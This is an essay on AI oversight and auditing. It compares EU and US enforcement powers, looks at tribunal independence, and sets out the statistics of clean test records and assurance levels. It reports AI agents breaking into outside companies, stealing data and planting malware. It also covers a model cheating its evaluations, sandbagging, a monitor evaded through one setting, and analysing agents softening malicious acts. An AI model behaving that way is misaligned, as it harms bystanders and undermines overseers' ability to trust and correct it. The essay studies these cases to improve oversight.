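The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go much further. Besides requiring the six-monthly assessments by licensed IVOs, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026 with four other sponsors. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will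 probably have to introduce it again.

The EU already has most of these powers. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and test models itself. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. A company that breaks the AI Act's rules, withholds information or denies access for an evaluation risks a fine. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

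These powers seem to help the AI Office get information even before it uses them. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face to both the AI Office and the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The same article notes recent doubts about whether US state laws could handle such an event. The Office has started with one of its weaker powers, sending binding requests for information in August. Its small evaluation unit would make stronger measures slow.

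| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Strongest power | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None | The companies |
| California SB 813 | Law, with agency procedures due by 2028 | Withdraw an auditor's designation | Developers, who must choose to have an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Require a yearly audit | Developers, and the state if they refuse |
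| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, not passed | Suspend or restrict development | Congress, then the Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Fine, restrict, withdraw or recall | The European Commission |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Block releases and internal training | Congress |

### Anthropic's two positions on blocking a model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the overall pace of progress. The second principle contains the strongest power. A government agency or licensed third party would test every frontier model, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training that presented "an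 unacceptable risk to the public".

Including internal training matters because a company can gain a great deal from a model it never sells, and a rule about releases would not cover that model. Amodei's speed limit, which has the same purpose, would prevent a much more capable model from helping to build its successors until a waiting period had passed, possibly 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

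Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei also wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in this after the summer's export order. It is still a good rule, because a company that can read the reasons for an order knows what to fix, and outsiders can tell whether the government treats competing companies alike.

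Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow government action only when an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The risk would also have to be large enough to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says this is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws whatever its chief executive writes, though he says he would love to be wrong.

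The wording makes a large practical difference. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and estimate a 2 percent chance that this leads to an attack killing 1,000 people within a year. Most regulators would call that expected loss of 20 lives unacceptable for any other product. But because no particular attack is under way, the company's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent. Once an attack was imminent, an order against the model would come too late to help much.

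"Unacceptable," by contrast, gives officials so much discretion that a government could use it against a company it disliked. A law could narrow the word by listing the test results that would justify an order, as long as the tests were updated as models advanced. Anthropic might support such a law. Amodei has promised to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's lobbying over the next year will show whether he keeps that promise.

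Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. Two experts Stanton interviewed disagree about its prospects. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. If Cohen is right, American AI companies will continue to face AI-specific legal consequences mainly from the states and foreign regulators such as the EU's.

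### Whether dependent bodies work better

These bodies are designed on the assumption that a checker should be independent of those it judges. The American law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo disputed this for international courts in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), arguing that governments get better results from tribunals that depend on them. Their model was the panel of arbitrators that two governments set up to settle one dispute. Each government helps to choose the arbitrators and can decline to choose them again, so the arbitrators look for a ruling that both can accept. Posner and Yoo argued that governments therefore bring cases to such panels and obey their rulings.

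A permanent court whose judges have secure jobs can follow its own moral ideas or favour other states. Posner and Yoo thought governments would respond by ignoring or avoiding such a court.

To test whether independent tribunals work better, Posner and Yoo compared international tribunals on features that make judges independent, such as permanent seats and the power to hear a case against a government's will. They judged each tribunal's success by whether governments used it and obeyed it, and whether the treaty behind it worked well. They found no sign that independent tribunals did better. Governments obeyed the International Court of Justice more often when both sides had agreed to bring the particular case. The share of states accepting the court's general authority had fallen, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985 while Nicaragua was suing it there. The strong European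 courts seemed to be exceptions, which Posner and Yoo attributed to Europe's unusual political integration.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They objected to the choice of tribunals and to how Posner and Yoo had measured independence. They also pointed out that governments had kept creating independent courts, which would be odd if dependent courts served them better. Their best example was world trade, where a government that lost a case could block the ruling against it under the old rules. The same governments gave up that veto when they founded the WTO in 1995.

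Helfer and Slaughter proposed a theory of "constrained independence", in which governments want judges who can rule against them, because otherwise nobody would believe the governments' promises. The governments then limit the judges less directly, through the wording of treaties, the choice of candidates, public criticism and budgets.

The evidence on compliance is weaker than it looks. Two governments that agree to send a border dispute to arbitration have usually decided to accept the result, so their compliance is little evidence of the arbitrators' influence. A tribunal can also achieve perfect compliance by requiring almost nothing. On the other hand, governments sometimes create institutions that fail, so the popularity of independent courts does not prove that they work.

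Later events at the WTO partly support both sides. The United States disabled the Appellate Body because it disliked independent rulings, as Posner and Yoo's theory would predict. But other governments quickly set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, which suggests they valued a judge they could not control. The constraints that Helfer and Slaughter described failed here because one member could veto appointments and was willing to do so every time.

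Posner and Yoo's argument about governments, even if correct, would not justify letting AI companies choose their own auditors. The arbitrators they describe depend on both parties, so one who favours either side risks not being appointed again by the other. An auditor hired by a developer depends only on that developer. The people a faulty model might harm have no say in whether the auditor is hired or rehired.

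A developer and a body representing its customers could agree on an auditor, and each could reject a candidate who seemed biased. This would probably work well for disputes between a developer and a large buyer, such as whether a model met the terms of a hospital's contract. It would work badly for risks to people outside the contract, because the hospital and the developer might both prefer that nobody investigated.

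### Strong bodies attract pressure

Stronger powers give companies more reason to influence the people who hold them. Lobbying against an unfavourable decision is worth up to the amount the decision would cost the company, multiplied by the reduction in its probability. A critical report might cost a developer $20 million in sales, while an order that kept a model off the market for 60 days might cost $10 million a day, or $600 million. Lobbying that reduced the probability of either by five percentage points would be worth up to $1 million for the report and $30 million for the order.

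A developer with $30 million at stake could afford a large lobbying campaign or well-paid jobs for former officials. Rules on members' terms, removal and later employment therefore matter more for a body that can stop a model than for one that only writes reports. Giving an existing advisory panel the power to block releases without changing those rules would make it less independent.

A body with little formal power can still face political interference. Neither the American testing centre nor the US vaccine committee can give orders, yet the White House removed the centre's director and Kennedy dismissed the whole committee. Both bodies had influence, and politicians who wanted to control that influence could do so easily.

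Weakness protects a body from capture when nobody listens to it. Myanmar's ministry did not need to capture the ILO, because it expected businesses to ignore the resolution. If none of the companies that a testing organisation assesses try to influence it, its reports may not matter.

Having separate bodies make findings and impose penalties gives some protection from both dangers. The ILO's commissions of inquiry decide what happened, and a political assembly decides what to do about it. In the EU, the panel issues warnings and the Commission imposes fines. A company that wanted to avoid a penalty would have to influence two bodies with different members. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes this separation almost necessary, because members of a body that enforces the law can probably no longer be protected from dismissal.

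The weak point is the hand-off of reports, since an official can receive an alarming one and do nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor record its decisions not to act and have someone review them. They would also limit emergency stops to a short period that only an independent body could extend, and give companies a fast right of appeal. These rules would discourage officials from being either too timid or too reckless. However, three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision record, so they have an interest in its adoption.

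### Disclosure first, or consequences first

An audit that leads to nothing can be worse than no audit if people take it as proof of safety. Scholl draws this lesson from the AAA ratings that failed in 2008. Bogen describes a milder case, in which HireVue could point customers to an audit that they couldn't easily read.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the same of AI companies. They predict that every developer will express support, most will publish something that outsiders can't check, and markets will assume that someone has dealt with the problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extend the objection to Amodei's plan, even though it includes a power to block models. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are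 right, giving evaluators more power would not help, because evaluators would still approve dangerous models by mistake.

The case for starting with disclosure is that policymakers don't yet know enough to write good rules. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues warn that early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

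One company can also start disclosing without waiting for its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues put publication first, followed by a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions, and then a law. They point to American banks, which examined one another through the New York clearing house before the country had a central bank. The clearing house published what it found and could expel a member that failed. Legislators later gave that work to public supervisors.

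Non-binding findings can gain authority over time. The International Labour Organization's experts wrote about the right to strike for decades without any power to enforce their views, and in 2026 the International Court of Justice said it could give such views great weight. This process may be too slow for AI. If a leading developer releases a model every two months, ten years of disclosure would cover about sixty models, and the evidence about the early ones would be of little use for judging the latest.

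The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different documents. Scholl objects to labels such as AAA, which discourage buyers from looking further. Under SB 53, companies report incidents and describe their methods, which gives outsiders material to investigate. A state could therefore require disclosure immediately but bar companies from advertising that they passed an audit until failing one had a consequence. California has partly done the reverse, since it will designate approved auditors by 2028 without requiring anyone to publish the audits.

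A legislature that starts with disclosure could also set in advance what would trigger the next step. Stock exchanges decide before any crash how far prices must fall to halt trading, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. A law might, for instance, require outside approval for further training above a set size if two developers reported models escaping their test environments within a year. Companies would then have a reason to hide escapes, so the law would need to penalize concealing an incident more heavily than having one.

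## How assessing an AI system differs from judging a government or an employer

A regulator can fine a company or block a model only after someone has found a fault, and finding faults in AI systems requires different methods from finding them in governments. The ILO's legal experts read a country's laws and decide whether they comply with a treaty, while an AI auditor runs experiments on the system. Secure terms and independent pay protect both from pressure, but an auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if an experiment is badly designed.

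### Reading a treaty and testing a machine

If a union complains to the ILO that a ministry refused to register it, the ministry can explain its reasons, the union can dispute them, and the committee decides whether the refusal broke the convention. An auditor who has to find out whether a model would help someone break into a hospital's network needs to test the model, because no text settles the question, the model's descriptions of its own behavior are unreliable, and the developer, who knows the model best, has an interest in the answer.

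| Feature | Labour committee judging a government | Auditor assessing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does this law or act break the convention? | How often does this system fail, and when? |
| Evidence | Laws, reports and accounts from both sides | Test results, logs and company records |
| Who can answer questions | The government and the people it affected | Mainly the developer |
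| Change over time | Laws change slowly and in public | A developer can change a system overnight |
| Behaviour under examination | Officials may hide abuses, but victims can describe them | A model may behave differently in a test |
| How outsiders check the finding | They read the same texts and argue | They need the same version and often the same test |
| How a dispute ends | A vote or a court ruling | A better test, if someone can build one |

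Governments also hide things from investigators, so the difference is partly one of degree. But when Myanmar kept an ILO commission out, the commission could still interview witnesses, including refugees, in neighbouring countries. If a developer shuts out an auditor, the auditor has no equivalent group to interview. Former employees come closest, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements.

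Governments normally publish changes to their labour laws, and the ILO asks for reports on the most important conventions only every three years. An AI developer can connect a model to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They also point out that a developer runs many systems at once, including internal models with wider permissions than the public product, so an accurate audit of the flagship model can still mislead readers about the company.

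### What a clean record rules out

One jailed organiser shows that a government has broken a convention, just as one successful break-in shows that a model can carry one out. Approving a model is harder, because the auditor has to make a judgement about failures that did not occur.

Suppose a model fails in none of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

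(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an AI system completes 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 percent, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. An AI tutor that passed this test and holds 100,000 conversations a day could still go wrong in about 1,000 of them. Ruling out more than one bad conversation a day would take 300,000 trials without a failure. These limits are the same whether the company's own staff or an independent auditor runs the trials.

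An auditor's independence still affects the data that go into the formula. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent, so an auditor who dismisses that failure as a glitch changes the finding considerably.

The trials also have to be independent of one another. If an auditor writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, and the model always handles the ten versions alike, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the bound is nearly 10 percent.

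The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker searches for a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random, and may then share it with thousands of people. Auditors can search for such prompts too, which evaluators call red-teaming, but no simple formula turns a search that finds nothing into a failure rate. Such a result is stronger evidence when the searchers had more skill and time.

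A second safeguard can help where more trials would cost too much. If auditors have shown that a model fails at most 1 percent of the time and that a separate filter misses at most 1 percent of those failures, harmful answers should get through at most once in 10,000 attempts. But auditors have to test the filter on the model's actual failures, because a prompt that makes the model fail may also make the filter fail.

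### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test is valid if it measures what its designers say it measures. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much validity can matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Sol often cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, so METR had to decide how to count those attempts.

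METR's long-task score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a score of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from five to 40 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

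How to count cheating depends on what the assessment is for. An employer who wants to know how much programming the model can do should count it as failure. Someone who fears that a model will break rules to reach a goal might see a successful cheat as worrying evidence of ability. Estimates for the strongest models also rest on very few results because, according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

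An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would not have produced a better measurement, because it would have had the same tasks and the same three answers. METR takes no payment from developers, but METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR still published its doubts about the measurement.

A test can also measure an ability accurately but in conditions that differ too much from real use. Models may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to avoid triggering restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by taking real users' conversations with an earlier model and having the new model answer instead. This is more realistic than asking experts to invent tricky prompts, but an outside auditor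 cannot copy the method without the company's records of user conversations.

Assessors in other fields check their methods against evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator, which compares computer predictions of how a reactor will behave with experimental data, and reviews in forensic science that examine how much evidence supports a technique. They argue that wide use and professional acceptance do not make a method valid. AI auditors could compare test results with what happens after release. If a test implied one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations and the logs showed one in 500, the test would need replacing. This works for common harms, but there are no past cases of a rare catastrophe to compare with.

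### What auditors need from the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an online interface and did not see how developers used them internally. A test in March 2026 made clearer what they had missed. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

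The developer also decides how much time evaluators get. OpenAI at first gave the three people investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face two days on its premises and chose about 285 transcripts of agents' work for them to study. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, and they ended up with six days and about 1,300 transcripts. They still could not experiment on the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Greenblatt and the other two investigators praised the company's openness, but said they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They said this worry had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though not their conclusions.

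Few people are qualified to assess AI systems. Law schools in most countries teach labour law, so the ILO can find 20 experts who have never worked for the government under review. But people usually learn to test frontier models at a frontier developer or one of a few evaluation groups, where they may also come to share the same school of thought. Charnock and colleagues expect that having evaluators work inside companies will leave fewer people to test models before release.

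For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on auditing, testing, standards or training for AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical and legal knowledge and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify them.

Much of the evidence about an AI system comes from its developer, which may not know that the evidence is incomplete. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time. An auditor who asked Anthropic for a list of incidents that spring could have received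 an honest answer that left out all three.

Sometimes the records auditors need do not exist. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) blame fast-moving development teams that treat documentation as optional. Governments can have the same difficulty when they buy software. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system and could not give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely answers.

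Auditors may also depend on the developer for their tools. The Hugging Face investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, which built that model, supplied about $400,000 of free use. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on it. The analysing agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms.

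The investigators found no specific case of lying but could not rule it out. They said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They were in a position like that of an ILO commission relying on interpreters supplied by the government it is investigating.

Using a rival's model would remove this dependence, but OpenAI would have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor with an interest in the result. Auditors could run an openly available model on their own computers, though it would probably be less capable. They could also have two models from different companies analyse the same material, then read the parts where the models disagree, although models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

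### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance address these dependencies by indicating how much an auditor saw and which assumptions remain untested. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
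| 2, moderate | Several months; deeper technical access, records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
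| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Real investigations do not fit the scale neatly. The one at OpenAI lasted six days, less than is usual for level 1, yet the investigators read agents' unedited reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The free computing they used was worth about as much as the estimated cost of a level 1 audit, so the estimates may be too low for investigations that involve huge numbers of agents. A single number also combines how deeply auditors looked with how much of the company they covered, which readers would want to know separately.

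An audit's assurance level describes how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, but buyers could easily mistake it for a safety grade. An auditor could reach a level 3 conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertised "level 2" without the conclusion would invite the misplaced trust that investors once gave AAA ratings. A standard rule could require companies to quote the level and the conclusion together.

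Auditors with more access may still not know what to measure. Brundage and colleagues accept that even level 3 leaves room for weaknesses that the industry has not yet discovered, for instance in the best methods for making models behave as intended. Findings can also go out of date, however much access auditors have. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the model version and settings it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. Aviation regulators and information-security certifiers already use versions of this rule, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI model must be to count as material.

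### Testing the testers

Forensic laboratories test their examiners on samples whose correct answers the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues propose such proficiency tests for AI evaluators. Accredited outside bodies would run them and, where possible, slip the test cases into routine work so that evaluators did not know which cases were real. Blind tests matter because people take more care when they know they are being graded.

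Organisers could train several small models, give some of them a hidden flaw such as leaking a password after a certain phrase, and ask evaluators to find the flawed ones. The results would show how much a pass from each evaluator lowers the chance that a model is flawed. If one model in five has such a flaw, an evaluator who finds 70 percent of the flaws and wrongly fails 10 percent of sound models would pass 78 models in every 100, including six flawed ones. A pass would cut the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the evaluator found 95 percent of the flaws instead, a pass would cut it to a little over 1 percent.

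An evaluator who found all ten planted flaws in a test might still miss a quarter of such flaws in general, by the same reasoning that applies to clean trials, so organisers would need dozens of cases. Evaluators who are good at finding planted flaws may also be worse at finding natural ones.

Blind tests would be hard to arrange for a whole audit, since evaluators working inside a company know whose model they are testing, but they would be easier for parts of the work. Before the Hugging Face transcripts reached the investigators, a third party could have added 50 invented ones with known misbehaviour. The share they missed would have given an error rate for both the people and the AI agents. The test would have required the developer's cooperation, and someone would have had to remove the invented transcripts before anyone drew conclusions from the rest.

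Proficiency tests measure whether an evaluator applies a method correctly, which rules on terms of office or funding cannot ensure. They work only where there is a right answer. An evaluator can also pass by correctly applying a useless method, so the method's validity needs a separate review.

### Secret questions and public criteria

Treaty rules have to be public, while many of the questions used to test AI systems have to stay secret. The ILO wants ministries to read Convention 87 and change their laws to comply. But if a developer obtains an auditor's questions and trains its model on the answers, the model may pass the test without being any safer.

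Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on private test questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors could add distinctive marker text to the questions and later check whether a model had learned it.

A developer needs to know in advance which abilities will lead to restrictions, but not the exact tests, just as a driving candidate needs the syllabus but not the exact questions. The US government keeps both the criteria and the tests secret in its framework for reviewing new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

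Anthropic disputed the government's June 2026 order against its models, saying that rivals' models could do the same things and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The article complained that there was no neutral way to settle the matter.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the secret tests. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, which oversees the National Security Agency, so they would be better able to find technical errors than to resist political pressure. Besides a threshold, the government could publish the abilities it tests, the number of questions and the error rate, and release questions once it stops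 using them.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Suppose evaluators find that an AI tutor helps many pupils learn to read but gives dangerous advice in about one conversation in 100,000. No statistical method can determine whether schools should use it, because people would disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk.

There is a case for letting experts measure risks and letting representatives of the affected groups, such as parents and pupils, decide which ones to accept. An expert who did both would substitute personal values for those of the people who bear the consequences. The separation also gives companies less reason to lobby the experts. Both the ILO and the scheme by Kalkar and colleagues separate findings from decisions in this way.

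The main objection is that measurement already involves choices about values. Someone has to decide which harms to test for, and a group that cares mainly about biological weapons may never measure whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants. Someone also has to decide how much certainty to require. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure at 95 percent confidence and about 460 at 99 percent. Technical knowledge alone is not enough to decide whether the extra certainty is worth the cost and delay. METR's decision on how to count cheating changed its estimate more than twentyfold.

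Representatives can also misuse the separation. A group that wants a product approved may attack the measurement to avoid defending the risk, much as employer representatives at the ILO disputed the experts' authority over strikes. Representatives may also treat an uncertain number as reliable. A committee told only "11 hours" about GPT-5.6 Sol would have decided without knowing how weak the figure was.

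Most of these problems would shrink if representatives took part before the tests as well as after them. They would choose which harms to look for and the highest failure rate they would accept. Kalkar and colleagues already want evaluators to record the question, the affected people and the proposed methods in a plan before testing starts, and representatives could approve that plan. Experts would then work without interference and report a range, or say that the evidence was insufficient. Setting the acceptable rate in advance would also make it harder to loosen it after a popular product failed to meet it.

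Consulting representatives before every release would be too slow. They could set limits once a year for each kind of use, such as tutoring or medical advice, and evaluators could apply those limits to each new version. Representatives would have to meet again only if a new kind of risk appeared or a result came close to a limit.

### Who would hold the workers' seats

Workers have seats at the ILO because they have unions, which they can join and whose leaders they can vote out. Most people affected by AI have nothing similar. The three companies that Anthropic's models broke into were harmed as bystanders, not as customers. Users and bystanders can also want opposite things, so a single seat for "the public" would have to represent conflicting interests. For example, a programmer may want a coding agent that seldom refuses a request, while the owner of a server that the agent might attack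 would prefer one that refuses more often.

| Possible seat-holder | Whom they could speak for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | People who work with AI or under its supervision | Answer to their members, not to other users or bystanders |
| Consumer organisations | Users | Few users belong to one |
| Hospitals, banks and other likely targets of attack | Bystanders | Often buy from the same developers |
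| Campaign groups | People worried about a particular harm | Answer to donors and committed supporters |
| Elected legislators | The general public | Little time, and a reason to protect national companies |
| Randomly chosen citizens | The general public | New to the subject, and nobody can vote them out |

Auditors can consult affected people without giving them seats on the auditing body. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that counts end-users and affected communities among a system's stakeholders and includes interview questions for each group. They tried it on two systems, including one that a public agency used to allocate housing help. Someone waiting for a home may know about a fault that never appears in the agency's data, but an interview gives that person no power over whether the agency keeps the system.

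Seat-holders would also need more information than current proposals would give the public. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, communities would get only the public statement and anonymous patterns, and only after the evaluation. People deciding whether to accept a risk on that basis would know less about it than anyone else involved. Seat-holders would need to see the relevant findings in confidence, as the scheme already allows arbitrators to do.

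The best choice of members probably depends on the system. The people affected by an AI tutor in schools are easy to identify, so teachers' unions, parents' associations and older pupils could fill the seats. A general-purpose model may affect almost anyone, and any organised group would represent only a small and unusual part of the public. Randomly chosen citizens seem a better choice for such a model. They have no members to please or second term to seek, and few would expect a job from a developer. Their inexperience is a serious drawback, because they would depend heavily on whoever explained the evidence to them. They would need enough time to question the developers and the evaluators, and advisers whom neither had chosen.
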